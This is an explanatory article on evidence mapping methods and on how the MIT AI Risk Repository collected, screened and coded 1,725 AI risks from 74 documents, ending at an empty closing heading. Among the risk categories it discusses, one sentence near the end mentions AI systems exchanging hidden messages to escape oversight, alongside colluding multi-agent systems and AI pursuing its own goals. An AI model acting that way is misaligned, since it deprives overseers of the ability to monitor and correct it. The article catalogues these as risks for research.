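# Scoping reviews, AI risk repositories and evidence gap maps

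## What evidence maps do and how they differ from systematic reviews

Evidence mapping is a group of methods for finding and sorting published work on a broad topic, usually without judging its quality. Its products include scoping reviews, evidence and gap maps (grids of studies) and searchable databases of risks. Researchers in health, education and international development developed these methods from the early 2000s onwards to complement systematic reviews, which cover narrower topics in more depth. AI risk researchers have since adopted them.

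Suppose a bank wants to know whether software that flags cloned voices on customer calls reduces fraud. It needs a systematic review, in which researchers find every study that tested such software, discount the badly designed ones and combine the rest into an answer. A research funder who wants to know what has been studied about AI and fraud needs an evidence map instead, because there is no single effect to estimate. The map lists the studies and sorts them by type of fraud, type of safeguard, country and so on. Readers usually have to open the studies to learn what they found. Saran and White (2018), in *Evidence and gap maps*, compared the practice of fifteen organisations and remarked that people who commission maps often misunderstand this point.

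### Definitions

In a systematic review, researchers search for studies by a stated protocol, appraise them and combine their findings to answer a narrow question. Appraising a study means judging how well its design and conduct protect its results from error. In a scoping review, researchers also follow a stated search protocol, but they chart what exists on a broad topic and usually don't appraise the studies. An evidence and gap map (EGM) is a grid, most often of interventions by outcomes, whose cells hold the studies and reviews that address each pair. A risk repository is a searchable database of risks that researchers have collected from published sources and sorted into common categories.

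| | Question | Unit collected | Appraisal | Output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | Does this safeguard reduce fraud? | Studies of one intervention and a few outcomes | Required | A combined result, statistical or narrative | Decisions on policy and practice |
| Scoping review | What have people written about AI and fraud, and in what terms? | Studies, reviews and non-empirical writing | Usually none | A descriptive account with tables | Clarifying concepts, finding gaps, planning a systematic review |
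| Evidence and gap map | Which safeguards have researchers tested, and against which outcomes? | Original studies and reviews | Optional | An interactive grid | Setting research priorities |
| Risk repository | Which AI risks have people named? | Single risks from published documents | Usually none | A searchable database with a taxonomy | Looking up risks and checking a list for omissions |

Unlike the other rows, the last row counts entries in a risk repository. Each entry is a published statement that something could go wrong, and it need not be based on any study.

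In practice, authors use these labels loosely. Campbell, Tricco and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)*, found that some papers use "mapping" and "scoping" as synonyms and others use them as opposites. They attributed much of this to the academic traditions in which the papers' authors trained. *Clarifying differences between reviews within evidence ecosystems* (2019) reserves "scoping" for a quick and openly unsystematic look at a literature. A review's label is therefore a poor guide to how it was done, so readers have to check the methods section.

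Campbell and colleagues would still keep the terms apart, partly because scoping reviewers may develop their categories as they read, whereas EGM teams normally fix the rows and columns beforehand, so a cell can turn out to be empty. Without predefined cells, reviewers have to infer the gaps, and Campbell and colleagues point out that a team may be strongly invested in finding that its own planned research is what is missing.

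### The steps they share

Researchers follow much the same steps to make all of these products. They set the scope, search, screen what they find, extract and code information from it, display the result and (in principle) update it.

Reviewers of interventions commonly set the scope with the PICOS scheme: population, intervention, comparison, outcome and study design. For the bank these might be its customers, the voice-clone detector, calls without the detector, money lost, and controlled trials. For a map, the intervention and the outcome each become a list, and the two lists form the rows and columns. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) calls this the most important stage of the work. The guidance sets standards for the Campbell Collaboration, an international body that publishes reviews of social policy. It recommends four to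 six main headings for the rows and the same for the columns, with about as many subheadings under each, on the principle of "a few large holes" rather than many small ones. Very fine categories require more judgement from the coders and make the map hard to navigate. They are also hard to avoid, because the experts and agencies consulted tend to want a heading for their own programme.

Screening removes most of the references that a search finds. In *Scoping Studies*, Arksey and O'Malley (2005) described their review of services for people who care for someone with a mental health problem. They searched sixteen databases, reference lists, key journals and the holdings of relevant organisations, and found 3,867 references. Two reviewers applied the inclusion criteria to all of them, and the team obtained about 480 articles in full and kept 204. They wrote the criteria after they had begun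 to know the literature, whereas systematic reviewers set theirs at the start. White and colleagues estimate that a map of a whole policy sector usually requires screening 15,000 to 30,000 studies, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a systematic review.

Extraction means copying out facts about each item, and coding means assigning the item to a category. Mappers record a few features, such as the intervention, outcome, country and study design. Systematic reviewers also extract the size of each effect. A map consists of little except its coding, so coding errors are especially damaging. Campbell's guidance calls for a written dictionary of categories and a trial run on 20 to 30 studies. White (2021) adds in *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* that two people should screen and code every study. Practice falls well short of these standards. Khalil, Welch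 and colleagues (2025) report in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* that more than 70% of the mapping reviews in their earlier survey had no protocol.

On the finished grid, the size of the bubble in each cell shows the number of studies, and clicking the cell lists them. Adding up the bubbles gives too high a total, because a study of three interventions appears in three rows. A map may also list several papers from the same study as separate entries. On one map of homelessness research, around twenty entries come from a single trial of a housing programme in five Canadian cities.

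A map starts to go out of date on the day the search ends. Saran and White consider maps more than two to three years old less useful for setting research priorities, and they prefer annual updates where a field changes rapidly. Acosta, Kang and Shisler (2025), in *Evidence Gap Maps as a Tool for Evidence-Informed Decision-Making*, written for the Inter-American Development Bank, recommend updating every three to five years, depending on the pace of new evidence and the money available. Annual updates suit the AI literature better because it changes so quickly.

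### What reviewers save and lose by skipping appraisal

Skipping quality appraisal saves work. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which promotes evaluations of development programmes, allows three to six months for a map. It rates the systematic reviews on its maps but not the original studies, because it considers rating those too time-consuming. Skipping appraisal also lets reviewers map very different documents together, since no single checklist suits a randomised trial, a government report and a philosophical essay.

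Mapping saves less time than one might expect, because the broader search takes up much of the time saved by going into less depth. Arksey and O'Malley's scoping review took three full-time staff and an information specialist six months, and they warned funders against treating scoping as a cheap alternative to a systematic review. White and colleagues allow six to twelve months for a map.

Reviewers give up any means of telling a well-studied topic from a badly studied one. Arksey and O'Malley conceded that their own method, the scoping study, will not necessarily reveal a gap where research exists but is poor. *Evidence Gap Maps* (Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues, 2013) reports that a map 3ie made in 2011 of research on HIV/AIDS programmes contained 43 completed systematic reviews, only eight of which were rated high confidence. Without the ratings, a reader would have seen a fairly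 full grid and might have concluded that the subject was well studied.

A map without appraisal also encourages vote counting, in which readers tally studies for and against an intervention as if all were equally large and sound. Saran and White criticize a well-known matrix of policing research for encouraging this by marking each study with the direction of its result. The studies in that matrix were appraised, so the danger must be greater in maps whose studies were not.

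Methodologists disagree about how much quality appraisal an evidence map needs. Campbell's guidance recommends that mappers appraise everything they include, permits them to appraise only the reviews, and advises against appraising nothing. Khalil and colleagues think appraisal is essential only when the question concerns outcomes, effect sizes or the impact of interventions. On their view, a catalogue of hazards can do without it. *Systematic mapping of threats to U.S. beef production*, a recent example from agriculture, applied no formal quality tool. Their view seems reasonable, since checklists designed for trials mostly don't apply to a list of possible harms. But published claims about risks also vary in how well they are supported, and a catalogue without appraisal presents strong and weak claims in the same format.

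### How the methods developed

Saran and White trace the first evidence maps to 2003, when a group at Yale mapped research on complementary medicine and the EPPI-Centre, a British review unit, published a map of research on how students plan their own learning. Scoping reviews have a separate origin in the social sciences. Most guidance on them goes back to Arksey and O'Malley, who proposed five stages in 2005: identify the question, find the relevant studies, select among them, chart the data, and collate and report the results. They added an optional consultation with practitioners and service users, which in their own study revealed problems that the literature had neglected.

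In 2010, 3ie produced its first gap map, on how agricultural programmes affect health and nutrition. Its maps combined a grid of interventions and outcomes, colour-coded ratings of the reviews, and links from each cell to a summary of the research. By 2025, 3ie had made more than forty. The Campbell Collaboration piloted the format in 2017. *Evidence and gap maps* (Saran, 2020) records that Campbell's journal published its first two maps in March 2020, one of 396 studies of agroforestry and one of 166 studies of programmes for people with disabilities. White and colleagues published their guidance that November.

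Scoping reviews have had a reporting checklist, PRISMA-ScR, since 2018. It extends PRISMA, the standard checklist for systematic reviews, and lists what authors should disclose: the rationale, the eligibility criteria, the sources they searched, and how they charted the data. Mapping reviews have no such checklist, and Khalil and colleagues suggest adapting PRISMA-ScR until one exists. Following a checklist doesn't guarantee a good review, but it helps readers see why a review is poor.

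### Two kinds of gap

A cell with few or no original studies is a primary-study gap, which Snilstveit and colleagues call an "absolute" gap. Filling it requires new research. The Campbell map of disability programmes contains such a gap, since most of the studies came from Iran, India and Turkey and very few from sub-Saharan Africa.

A synthesis gap is a cell in the map that has original studies but no adequate recent review of them. White gives the example of homelessness, where a map of 264 studies contained only 21 reviews, most of them about health. The British centre that had commissioned the map chose three topics and paid for a systematic review of each. The reviewers took their studies from the map and did not search for more.

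Funders can waste a good deal of money if they confuse a gap in evidence, where original studies are lacking, with a gap in synthesis, where studies exist but no one has reviewed them. The HIV/AIDS map included two systematic reviews of treatment and care programmes, such as family support and help for affected children, that found no eligible studies. A map of original studies, made beforehand, would have shown that there was nothing to review. White and colleagues stress that a map containing only reviews can reveal gaps in synthesis but not gaps in evidence, because a cell may be empty even when fifty trials exist that no one has reviewed. The Swedish agency for health technology assessment uses the term differently and declares an evidence gap wherever no good systematic review exists, however many trials there are. In a risk repository, a category with few entries reflects how rarely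 writers have named a risk, and what that implies for research is a separate question.

### Why AI risk attracted mapping

Companies, governments, standards bodies and academics have all published classifications of AI risks, which reviewers call frameworks. Their categories overlap heavily but rarely match. "Privacy" may refer to a model that reproduces personal details from its training data, a company that stores its users' conversations, or a government that tracks people by their faces. Frameworks also use different words for the same risk, such as "hallucination" and "confabulation" for a model's false statements. To count how many frameworks mention a given risk, reviewers must first decide which entries mean the same thing. Evidence mappers face the same kind of coding problem.

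Much of this literature is also published quickly and outside journals, as preprints, company reports and government documents. A search of the usual academic databases alone would miss a large part of it. Scoping reviews can include these sources because they accept almost any kind of evidence, including writing that reports no data. Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review or scoping review?*, recommend a scoping review when the aim is to clarify concepts, survey a body of literature or identify gaps in knowledge, and all three aims apply here. A systematic review needs a narrow question and a set of comparable studies, and many AI risks have so far had neither. By 2020, researchers had mapped the ethics of AI in health care. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks drawn from published frameworks, extended the approach to AI risk as a whole.

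## How the MIT AI Risk Repository was built

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public spreadsheet of 1,725 risks that researchers copied from 74 published documents and sorted by cause and by type of harm. Most of the team works at the University of Queensland or at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the technical and economic side of computing. The team released the first version in August 2024 and explained its methods in a preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). The journal *Patterns* published the current account, also titled *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026.

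The team calls its work a rapid systematic review, which takes some shortcuts to save time. The work is closer to a scoping review, because the researchers did not grade the documents they found. Grading would have been hard anyway, since 32 of the 74 documents give no real account of their methods and only 12 define risk. The team's own definition, adapted from the Society for Risk Analysis, is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI, which is broad enough to cover almost any concern about the technology.

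### Inclusion rules

Slattery and colleagues looked for documents whose main purpose was to propose a classification of AI risks. They excluded documents that only discussed someone else's classification, because they wanted to copy each risk from its original source. The classification also had to apply across several places and industries, so a list of AI risks in hospitals or of the risks of one product, such as the image generator DALL-E, did not qualify. They excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials after pilot searches suggested that these would add many records to screen but few relevant ones. They also excluded work not in English, because they lacked the resources to find and translate it.

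The researchers registered this protocol in April 2024 and later added two more exclusions. One removed documents that covered only one category of risk. The other removed documents that discussed sources of risk in abstract terms or described procedures for assessing risk. The team disclosed both changes and explained that it wanted to keep only the most relevant documents. Such late changes are normal in scoping reviews.

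Excluding single-risk documents limits what anyone can infer from the database. Researchers who study one risk in depth usually write about that risk alone, so the rule excludes their work. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Long, Sebo and colleagues, appears in the journal article's reference list but is not among the 74 documents. The repository therefore records how often a risk appears in broad classifications, and a subject with a large specialist literature could still barely appear.

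The team does not seem to have applied its rules evenly. The database includes a 2025 report on multi-agent risks (harms that arise when several AI systems interact) and a 2023 article on harm to animals, and each document's risks all fall in a single subdomain. It also includes a summary report on a model for predicting credit risk, which seems to conflict with the rule against single-sector documents. The team could not code any risks from that report or from one other, but both count towards the 74.

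### The search

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. In Scopus, a record had to be in English and to have at least one term from each of these groups in its title, abstract or keywords:

- `"artificial intelligence" OR ai OR "artificial general intelligence" OR agi`
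- `framework OR taxonom* OR review`
- `risk OR harm OR hazard`

The asterisk matches any ending, so `taxonom*` finds both "taxonomy" and "taxonomies". The search terms "review" and "risk" are common in medical abstracts, and any review of AI in medicine that mentions a patient's risk of disease would match. This probably helps to explain why the team found 17,288 unique records, of which very few were relevant.

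But the search was narrow in that it had no terms for machine learning, algorithms, ethics or safety, which many writers on AI risk prefer. Slattery and colleagues found that their documents referred to risks using terms such as "AI ethics", "ethical concerns" and "social impacts".

The team partly made up for this in two ways. It checked the references of every document it had included and later works that cited those documents. It also sent its provisional list to the documents' authors and other experts and asked what was missing. Several documents found through citations have titles about ethics or "challenges", such as a 2024 article on the ethics of ChatGPT, and a search for "risk" could easily miss such work.

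### Screening with active learning

Two members of the team screened the records. They first judged the same 23 randomly chosen records separately and agreed on 21. For the rest they used ASReview, an open-source program based on active learning. A reviewer labels some records as relevant or irrelevant, and the program trains a statistical model on those labels. The model ranks the remaining records, the reviewer labels the one at the top, and the program retrains the model and ranks the records again. If this works, nearly all the relevant records come up early, and the reviewers can stop long before they have screened every record.

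The difficulty is knowing when to stop. The team followed a published procedure called SAFE. Each screener labelled a random 1% of the search results, 264 records in total, to give the model something to learn from. The first model judged records by their vocabulary. It gave most weight to words that were frequent in one record and rare in the others (a method called TF-IDF), and it estimated relevance with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The screeners planned to stop when four conditions held:

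1. They had found all of four key papers that they already knew to be relevant.
2. They had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records.
3. They had screened more than 10% of all the records.
4. The last 50 records had all been irrelevant.

Together these conditions are meant to ensure that screeners find 95% of the relevant records. The screeners met the last three but had not reached one of the key papers, which the model had ranked several thousand places further down. The team attributed this ranking to a bug.

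SAFE calls for a change of model at this point anyway, to find records the first one missed. The team switched to a neural network that used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so two abstracts can count as similar even if they share few words. Both screeners found the missing paper within the first two records the new model showed them. They continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. As a last check, they re-ranked the records they had rejected and screened them using the same stopping rule.

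The screeners read 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread, or 54% of the total. Whether it was safe to stop there depends mostly on how well the model ranked the records, because a run of 50 irrelevant records is weak evidence by itself. If one in a hundred of the remaining records were relevant and they came up in random order, such a run would occur about 60% of the time. The stopping rule works only if the model reliably puts relevant records first, and the first model failed to do so for one paper in four. The screeners noticed this because they knew the paper existed, and they could not have noticed that a paper they had never heard of was missing.

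The second model helped guard against missed documents because it ranked the records on a different basis, but a few eligible documents probably remain among the unread records. These are probably mostly obscure frameworks, since the citation search or the experts would have caught well-known ones.

The team assessed 91 documents in full. One screener read all of them and the other read a tenth, and they agreed on every document both read.

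### From 43 documents to 74

Forty-three documents passed and formed the first version of the repository. The team has since added 31 more. The supplement to the journal article records how the team found each one.

| Route | First version | Added later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database search | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| References and citations | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Expert suggestions | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 43 | 31 | 74 |

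All later additions came from suggestions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project that includes the repository, explains in *Repository Updates* (2024) that anyone can propose a document by email or through a form on the website. At least one reviewer checks each proposal against the inclusion criteria, and the public spreadsheet lists what the team accepted and rejected.

More than half of the repository's 74 documents therefore came from recommendations, and only 21 came from the database search. Recommendations are a good way to find government and company reports. The later additions include reports from the British government, the US standards agency NIST and a Chinese standards committee. But another team could repeat a database search and get much the same results, whereas recommendations depend on who has heard of the repository and what they read. If a risk appears in a larger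 share of documents in 2025 than in 2024, the literature may have changed, or a few specialists may have recommended documents that cover that risk.

### Copying out the risks

Five members of the team extracted the risks. For each one, they recorded the document's title, authors, year and outlet, the name and description of the risk category and any subcategory, and the page number. They kept the original wording and tried not to interpret it, following grounded theory, a qualitative approach in which researchers draw concepts from the material and avoid imposing their own. The repository's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, links every entry to its source and to supporting quotations, so users can check it against the original.

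The same risk can appear many times among the 1,725 entries, so the number of different risks is smaller. For example, a document's "privacy risks" category and its subcategory on leaks of sensitive information can each be an entry, and other documents name the same risk again. Some of the 74 documents are also versions of one another, including three successive taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the interim and final editions of the first International AI Safety Report, and versions 0.5 and 1.0 of a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons.

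The number of entries also depends on how finely each document divides its subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added nine documents in April 2025 and another nine in December, but the first group yielded about 600 entries and the second only about 200. One very detailed framework can therefore raise a category's share of entries considerably. The share of documents that mention a risk is less sensitive to differences in detail, though near-duplicate documents still count separately.

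In the first version, the team could assign causes to 668 of the 777 entries. It set aside 43 because they did not fit its definition of risk, and another 65 gave too little information.

### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team developed categories for sorting the entries through best-fit framework synthesis, which is faster than building them from scratch by reading every entry and grouping similar ones. In this method, researchers choose the published framework closest to what they need and code a sample of their material with it. They look for common themes in whatever does not fit, then add, split or rename categories and code again, repeating the process until the categories fit nearly everything.

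The method produces a coherent scheme quickly, but the starting framework influences the result. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the initial framework as a lens. They tried to limit its influence by coding the exact wording of each entry.

The team soon found that one scheme would not be enough. Some documents classify risks by how they arise, with categories such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others list specific hazards, such as noisy training data or misuse. The broad categories are too vague to organise the specific hazards, so the team built two taxonomies and coded each entry against both.

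### The Causal Taxonomy

The team started its classification of causes from a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which was simple, widely cited and clearly defined. Yampolskiy set out eight pathways, based on when an AI system becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently, by its own development). For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "after deployment, on purpose".

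To make this usable for coding, the team separated the cause of a risk from the intention behind it. Three coders tested the result on a set of entries and had trouble with "cause", which seemed to include intention and timing. They replaced it with "actor", with the options AI, human, other and ambiguous. They included "other" partly because one document mentioned aliens. After a second trial, two coders cut each question to three options. Four experts and potential users then reviewed the scheme. One objected that "actor" confused agents with tools, since a gun used to kill someone is not an actor, and the team changed the word to "entity".

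| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI, Human, Other |
| Intent: is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, Unintentional, Other |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment, Other |

Early drafts had separate codes for risks that could arise in both ways and risks with unclear descriptions, but the simplified final version puts both under "Other". As a result, a user who filters for "Other" under Timing will find risks that occur both before and after deployment mixed with risks whose descriptions don't specify when they occur.

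### The Domain Taxonomy

For types of harm, the team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2022). It divides 20 risks among six areas: discrimination, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The team chose it because it was among the most cited documents in the collection and covered many of the topics that other frameworks shared.

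One author first coded 100 entries and discussed the results with a colleague. The entries that most often failed to fit the existing categories were about technical failures and security weaknesses in AI systems, so the team added a seventh domain for system safety and a subdomain for security. It also added subdomains for competition between developers and for failures of governance. The same author then coded another 100 entries, and the team reworded several categories so that they applied to AI in general and not only to language models. After he coded the remaining 577, the team split one subdomain in two, separating AI systems that pursue their own goals from AI systems that have dangerous capabilities. The first version had 23 subdomains, and the team added a 24th, for multi-agent risks, in 2025.

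The table gives the current scheme with shortened names.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 loss of privacy; 2.2 security weaknesses and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 false information; 3.2 damage to the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 disinformation and surveillance; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud and manipulation |
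| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance; 5.2 loss of human autonomy |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6.1 concentration of power; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 devaluation of human work; 6.4 competitive dynamics; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of capability or robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare and rights; 7.6 multi-agent risks |

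The subdomain numbers above follow the journal article, but the repository's web page uses 4.2 for fraud and 4.3 for cyberattacks and weapons. Anyone who combines data from different sources should therefore match subdomains by name.

The team acknowledges that the domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could belong to misinformation or to misuse. The coders assign each entry to the single subdomain that seems most relevant, which makes counting simple but hides the overlaps. It also makes the counts depend on where the team draws the lines between subdomains. An early draft had a separate subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, under system safety. The final version puts them mainly under misuse, because the team thinks harm from such weapons usually results from deliberate human decisions. Someone more worried about weapons malfunctioning might have classified them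 differently.

The starting framework visibly shaped the taxonomy in places. The 2023 article on harm to animals distinguishes intentional harms, unintentional harms and benefits that animals miss out on. The taxonomy has no subdomain for animals, and all the article's coded risks went under environmental harm, so the list of subdomains doesn't show that anyone had raised the subject.

Weidinger and colleagues, whose taxonomy the team used as a model, marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". The team also dropped this useful distinction, so the Domain Taxonomy presents a harm that has happened many times in the same way as one that someone has only imagined.

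### Coding one entry

One entry in the database begins, "Generative models are known for their substantial energy requirements", then mentions electricity, cooling water and hardware containing rare metals. It is easy to assign to the environmental harm subdomain (6.6), because the definition covers data centres' energy use and the materials in AI hardware.

The code for Timing is "Other". Slattery and colleagues use this entry as their example of a risk that occurs both before and after deployment, because a model consumes energy both when developers train it and when people use it.

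Entity is harder to code. The sentence is about what the models require, which suggests "AI", but people decide to build and run the models, which suggests "Human". Across the subdomain, the coders chose "AI" for 46% of entries, "Human" for 29% and "Other" for 25%. Some of this variation must come from differences in wording, but some may come from coders resolving the same doubt differently.

Intent raises a similar problem. Models use up cooling water as a side effect, so "Unintentional" is the natural choice, and it is the most common code in this subdomain. But the coders were supposed to go by the wording rather than infer intentions, and nothing in the sentence is about intent, so on a strict reading the code should be "Other". The whole entry would most likely be coded AI, Unintentional, Other and 6.6, though a careful coder could dispute two of the four codes.

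### How reliable the coding is

Three team members coded the first version, with one person coding each entry and bringing difficult cases to the others. Since the second version, a single author has extracted and coded the entries for each update, which falls short of the double coding that White recommends. With only one person, mistakes about what counts as a risk or how to classify it can go unnoticed.

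Slattery and colleagues list single-reviewer coding among the limitations of their work and acknowledge that they have not tested whether coders from outside the team would assign the same categories. Their agreement rates come from screening, where reviewers decided only whether to include a document. No comparable rate exists for the harder task of choosing among 24 subdomains.

This matters most for the smallest categories. A dozen errors would make little difference to a subdomain with more than a hundred entries, but a few could double or halve the count for AI welfare and rights, which accounts for less than 1% of entries. Since the database is public and includes the original wording, two outsiders could easily test the coding by classifying a few hundred entries themselves and comparing their choices with the team's. Until someone does this, small differences between subdomains are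 not worth interpreting.

The effect of the restriction to English is harder to assess. Eleven of the 74 documents have a corresponding author in China, but the repository includes only work written in English or translated into it. A government framework published only in Arabic, Spanish or Japanese would have been excluded, however influential it was at home. The database is therefore better evidence of English-language writers' concerns than of concerns worldwide.

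The entries also include no estimate of likelihood or severity, so an entry about a chatbot that swears counts the same as one about a biological weapon. One expert who reviewed the Causal Taxonomy suggested trying to record both because policymakers need them, but the team left this for later. Adding estimates during extraction would have been difficult because the team would have had to invent numbers that the documents did not supply. The initiative has since asked experts to rate the subdomains in a separate survey.

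The repository still works as a checklist despite these problems. Some entries are in the wrong subdomain, but this matters little to a company checking whether it has overlooked a type of risk. The problems become serious when someone uses the counts to argue that researchers neglect one risk more than another.

### Versions and updates

| Version | Date | Documents | Entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
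| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | over 1,600 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

At the end of 2024 the team said it intended to publish quarterly updates in 2025. It published two, in April and December, which is still more often than the yearly updates Saran and White recommend.

Each update takes skilled labour, since someone has to read the proposed documents, copy out the risks and code them. The project depends on grants to pay for this work, and its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Limited resources probably explain why one person now does work that several people shared in 2024, and why the team relies on suggestions and has not repeated its database search.

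The March 2026 journal article describes Version 4, and no later version had appeared by November 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website index lists the December 2025 update as the most recent, so the repository contains no framework published in 2026. The initiative's *About Us* page still gives the totals from Version 3.

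## Which risks the repository lists rarely, and how its contents compare with recorded harms

Slattery and colleagues found that the documents in the repository cover 8 of its 24 risk subdomains on average, with a range from 1 to 20. By their tables, only 13 of the 74 documents cover more than half of the subdomains. Three of the 13 are the taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues. One of these was the starting point for the repository's Domain Taxonomy, which partly explains the three documents' broad coverage.

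Slattery and colleagues conclude that most frameworks are partial and that an organisation relying on only one could miss important risks. This seems right, but it is hardly a criticism of the frameworks, since many authors never meant to cover every risk. The inclusion rules only required a document to cover more than one category. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, has entries in only two subdomains because it is about AI systems that could do exceptional damage.

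### The most and least covered subdomains

Coverage can mean the share of documents with at least one entry in a subdomain, or the subdomain's share of all entries. The table gives both for the first version (August 2024) and the current one, listing subdomains from most to least widely covered.

| Subdomain | Documents, 2024 | Documents, current | Entries, 2024 | Entries, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
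| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 54% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 61% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% | 56% | 9% | 8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 12% | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 20% | 16% | 2% | 1% |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 12% | 16% | 1% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | no such subdomain | 7% | no such subdomain | 3% |
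| AI welfare and rights | 2% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |

The AI welfare and rights subdomain covers the treatment of AI systems that might be able to feel pleasure or pain. The 3% is two documents. One is a 2016 conference paper by Meek and colleagues that reviewed the literature on the ethics and risks of AI, and the other is a 2025 document whose lead author, Risto Uuk, is also on the repository team. The subdomain probably has only three entries, because the published breakdown of their causes is entirely in thirds.

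### What changed after August 2024

Documents in the repository's first version covered an average of 7 of its 23 subdomains, with a range from 2 to 16. Most of the large changes since then have been increases. The share of documents that mention overreliance on AI rose from 24% to 33%, inequality and worse jobs from 34% to 44%, and disinformation and surveillance from 41% to 51%. The share that mention governance failure fell from 32% to 27%.

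The causes also shifted. In 2024 the coders attributed 51% of entries to AI systems and 34% to humans, and the current figures are 42% and 38%. This may reflect a change in how people think about AI risk, but the team's reliance on recommendations for new documents could also have produced it.

The repository had no subdomain for multi-agent risks until April 2025. Five of the 18 documents added since then (28%) have entries there, compared with none of the 56 added earlier. The older documents include a long report on AI assistants and a broad survey of alignment research, and it would be surprising if neither discussed how AI systems interact with one another. Coders probably filed such passages under other subdomains, and no one moved them. If so, the 7% share for all documents is too low. Growing interest in the subject may also explain some of the difference.

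### How the inclusion and coding rules lower some figures

The team excluded documents about a single category of risk, so ten new reports on AI welfare would generally leave that subdomain's figure at 3%. One new general framework that briefly mentioned AI welfare would raise it to 4%. AI welfare may have been left out of some general frameworks on purpose, since harm to an AI system is not obviously a risk from AI.

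In 2024, Slattery and colleagues described AI welfare, competitive dynamics and damage to the information ecosystem as "relatively underexplored". In their 2026 article, they wrote more carefully that AI welfare and multi-agent risks were not yet integrated into frameworks. The data support the newer wording but cannot show that researchers have failed to explore a subject.

The rule that each entry gets one subdomain also lowers some counts. If a document warns that AI-written propaganda will leave people unable to agree on basic facts, the coder could choose disinformation, which appears in 51% of documents, or damage to the information ecosystem, which appears in 16%, but not both. The same choice arises with AI systems that exchange hidden messages to escape oversight. Slattery and colleagues describe this under multi-agent risks, but a coder could reasonably have put it under AI pursuing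 its own goals, which appears in 49% of documents. The rule probably has the largest effect on small subdomains that overlap with large ones.

### An example: competition and multi-agent risks

Competitive dynamics is the risk that companies or countries racing to develop AI will neglect safety. It appears in more of the documents than multi-agent risks do (21% against 7%), but accounts for fewer of the repository's entries (1% against 3%).

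Slattery and colleagues publish rounded percentages, but one can work back from them to approximate counts.

| | Documents | Entries | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | about 15 | about 20 | 1.3 |
| Multi-agent risks | 5 | about 47 | 9 |

Most authors who discuss an AI race do so in a single entry. The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, by contrast, covers only multi-agent risks. It distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI systems fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and several factors that contribute to them, such as unequal information and feedback loops. It probably supplied a large part of the 47 entries. Without it, the number of documents would fall only from five to four, but the number of entries might fall by half or more.

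The share of documents is therefore the better guide to which risks authors tend to leave out. For example, toxic content ties with lack of capability or robustness as the largest subdomain in the repository, at 8% of entries, yet two-thirds of the documents have no entry on it.

### Risks before deployment

The coders classified 13% of entries as risks occurring before deployment, 62% as risks occurring after it and 25% as "Other". Slattery and colleagues suggest that this focus on deployed systems may lead people to overlook threats from development, and they propose human-caused risks before deployment as a research topic.

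The 13% understates how often authors consider development. Since "Other" includes risks that span both periods, the share of entries with some element before deployment could be between 13% and 38%, and 46 of the 74 documents have at least one such risk. The code also records when a risk occurs, which may be long after its cause. Developers usually introduce bias when they choose training data, but the coders placed 61% of entries on unfair discrimination after deployment and 16% before, presumably because no one is harmed until the system makes decisions about people.

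Most entries describe risks that arise after deployment. This is roughly what one would expect, since most harms occur only once people use a system. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they did not study.

### Comparing the repository with model cards and incidents

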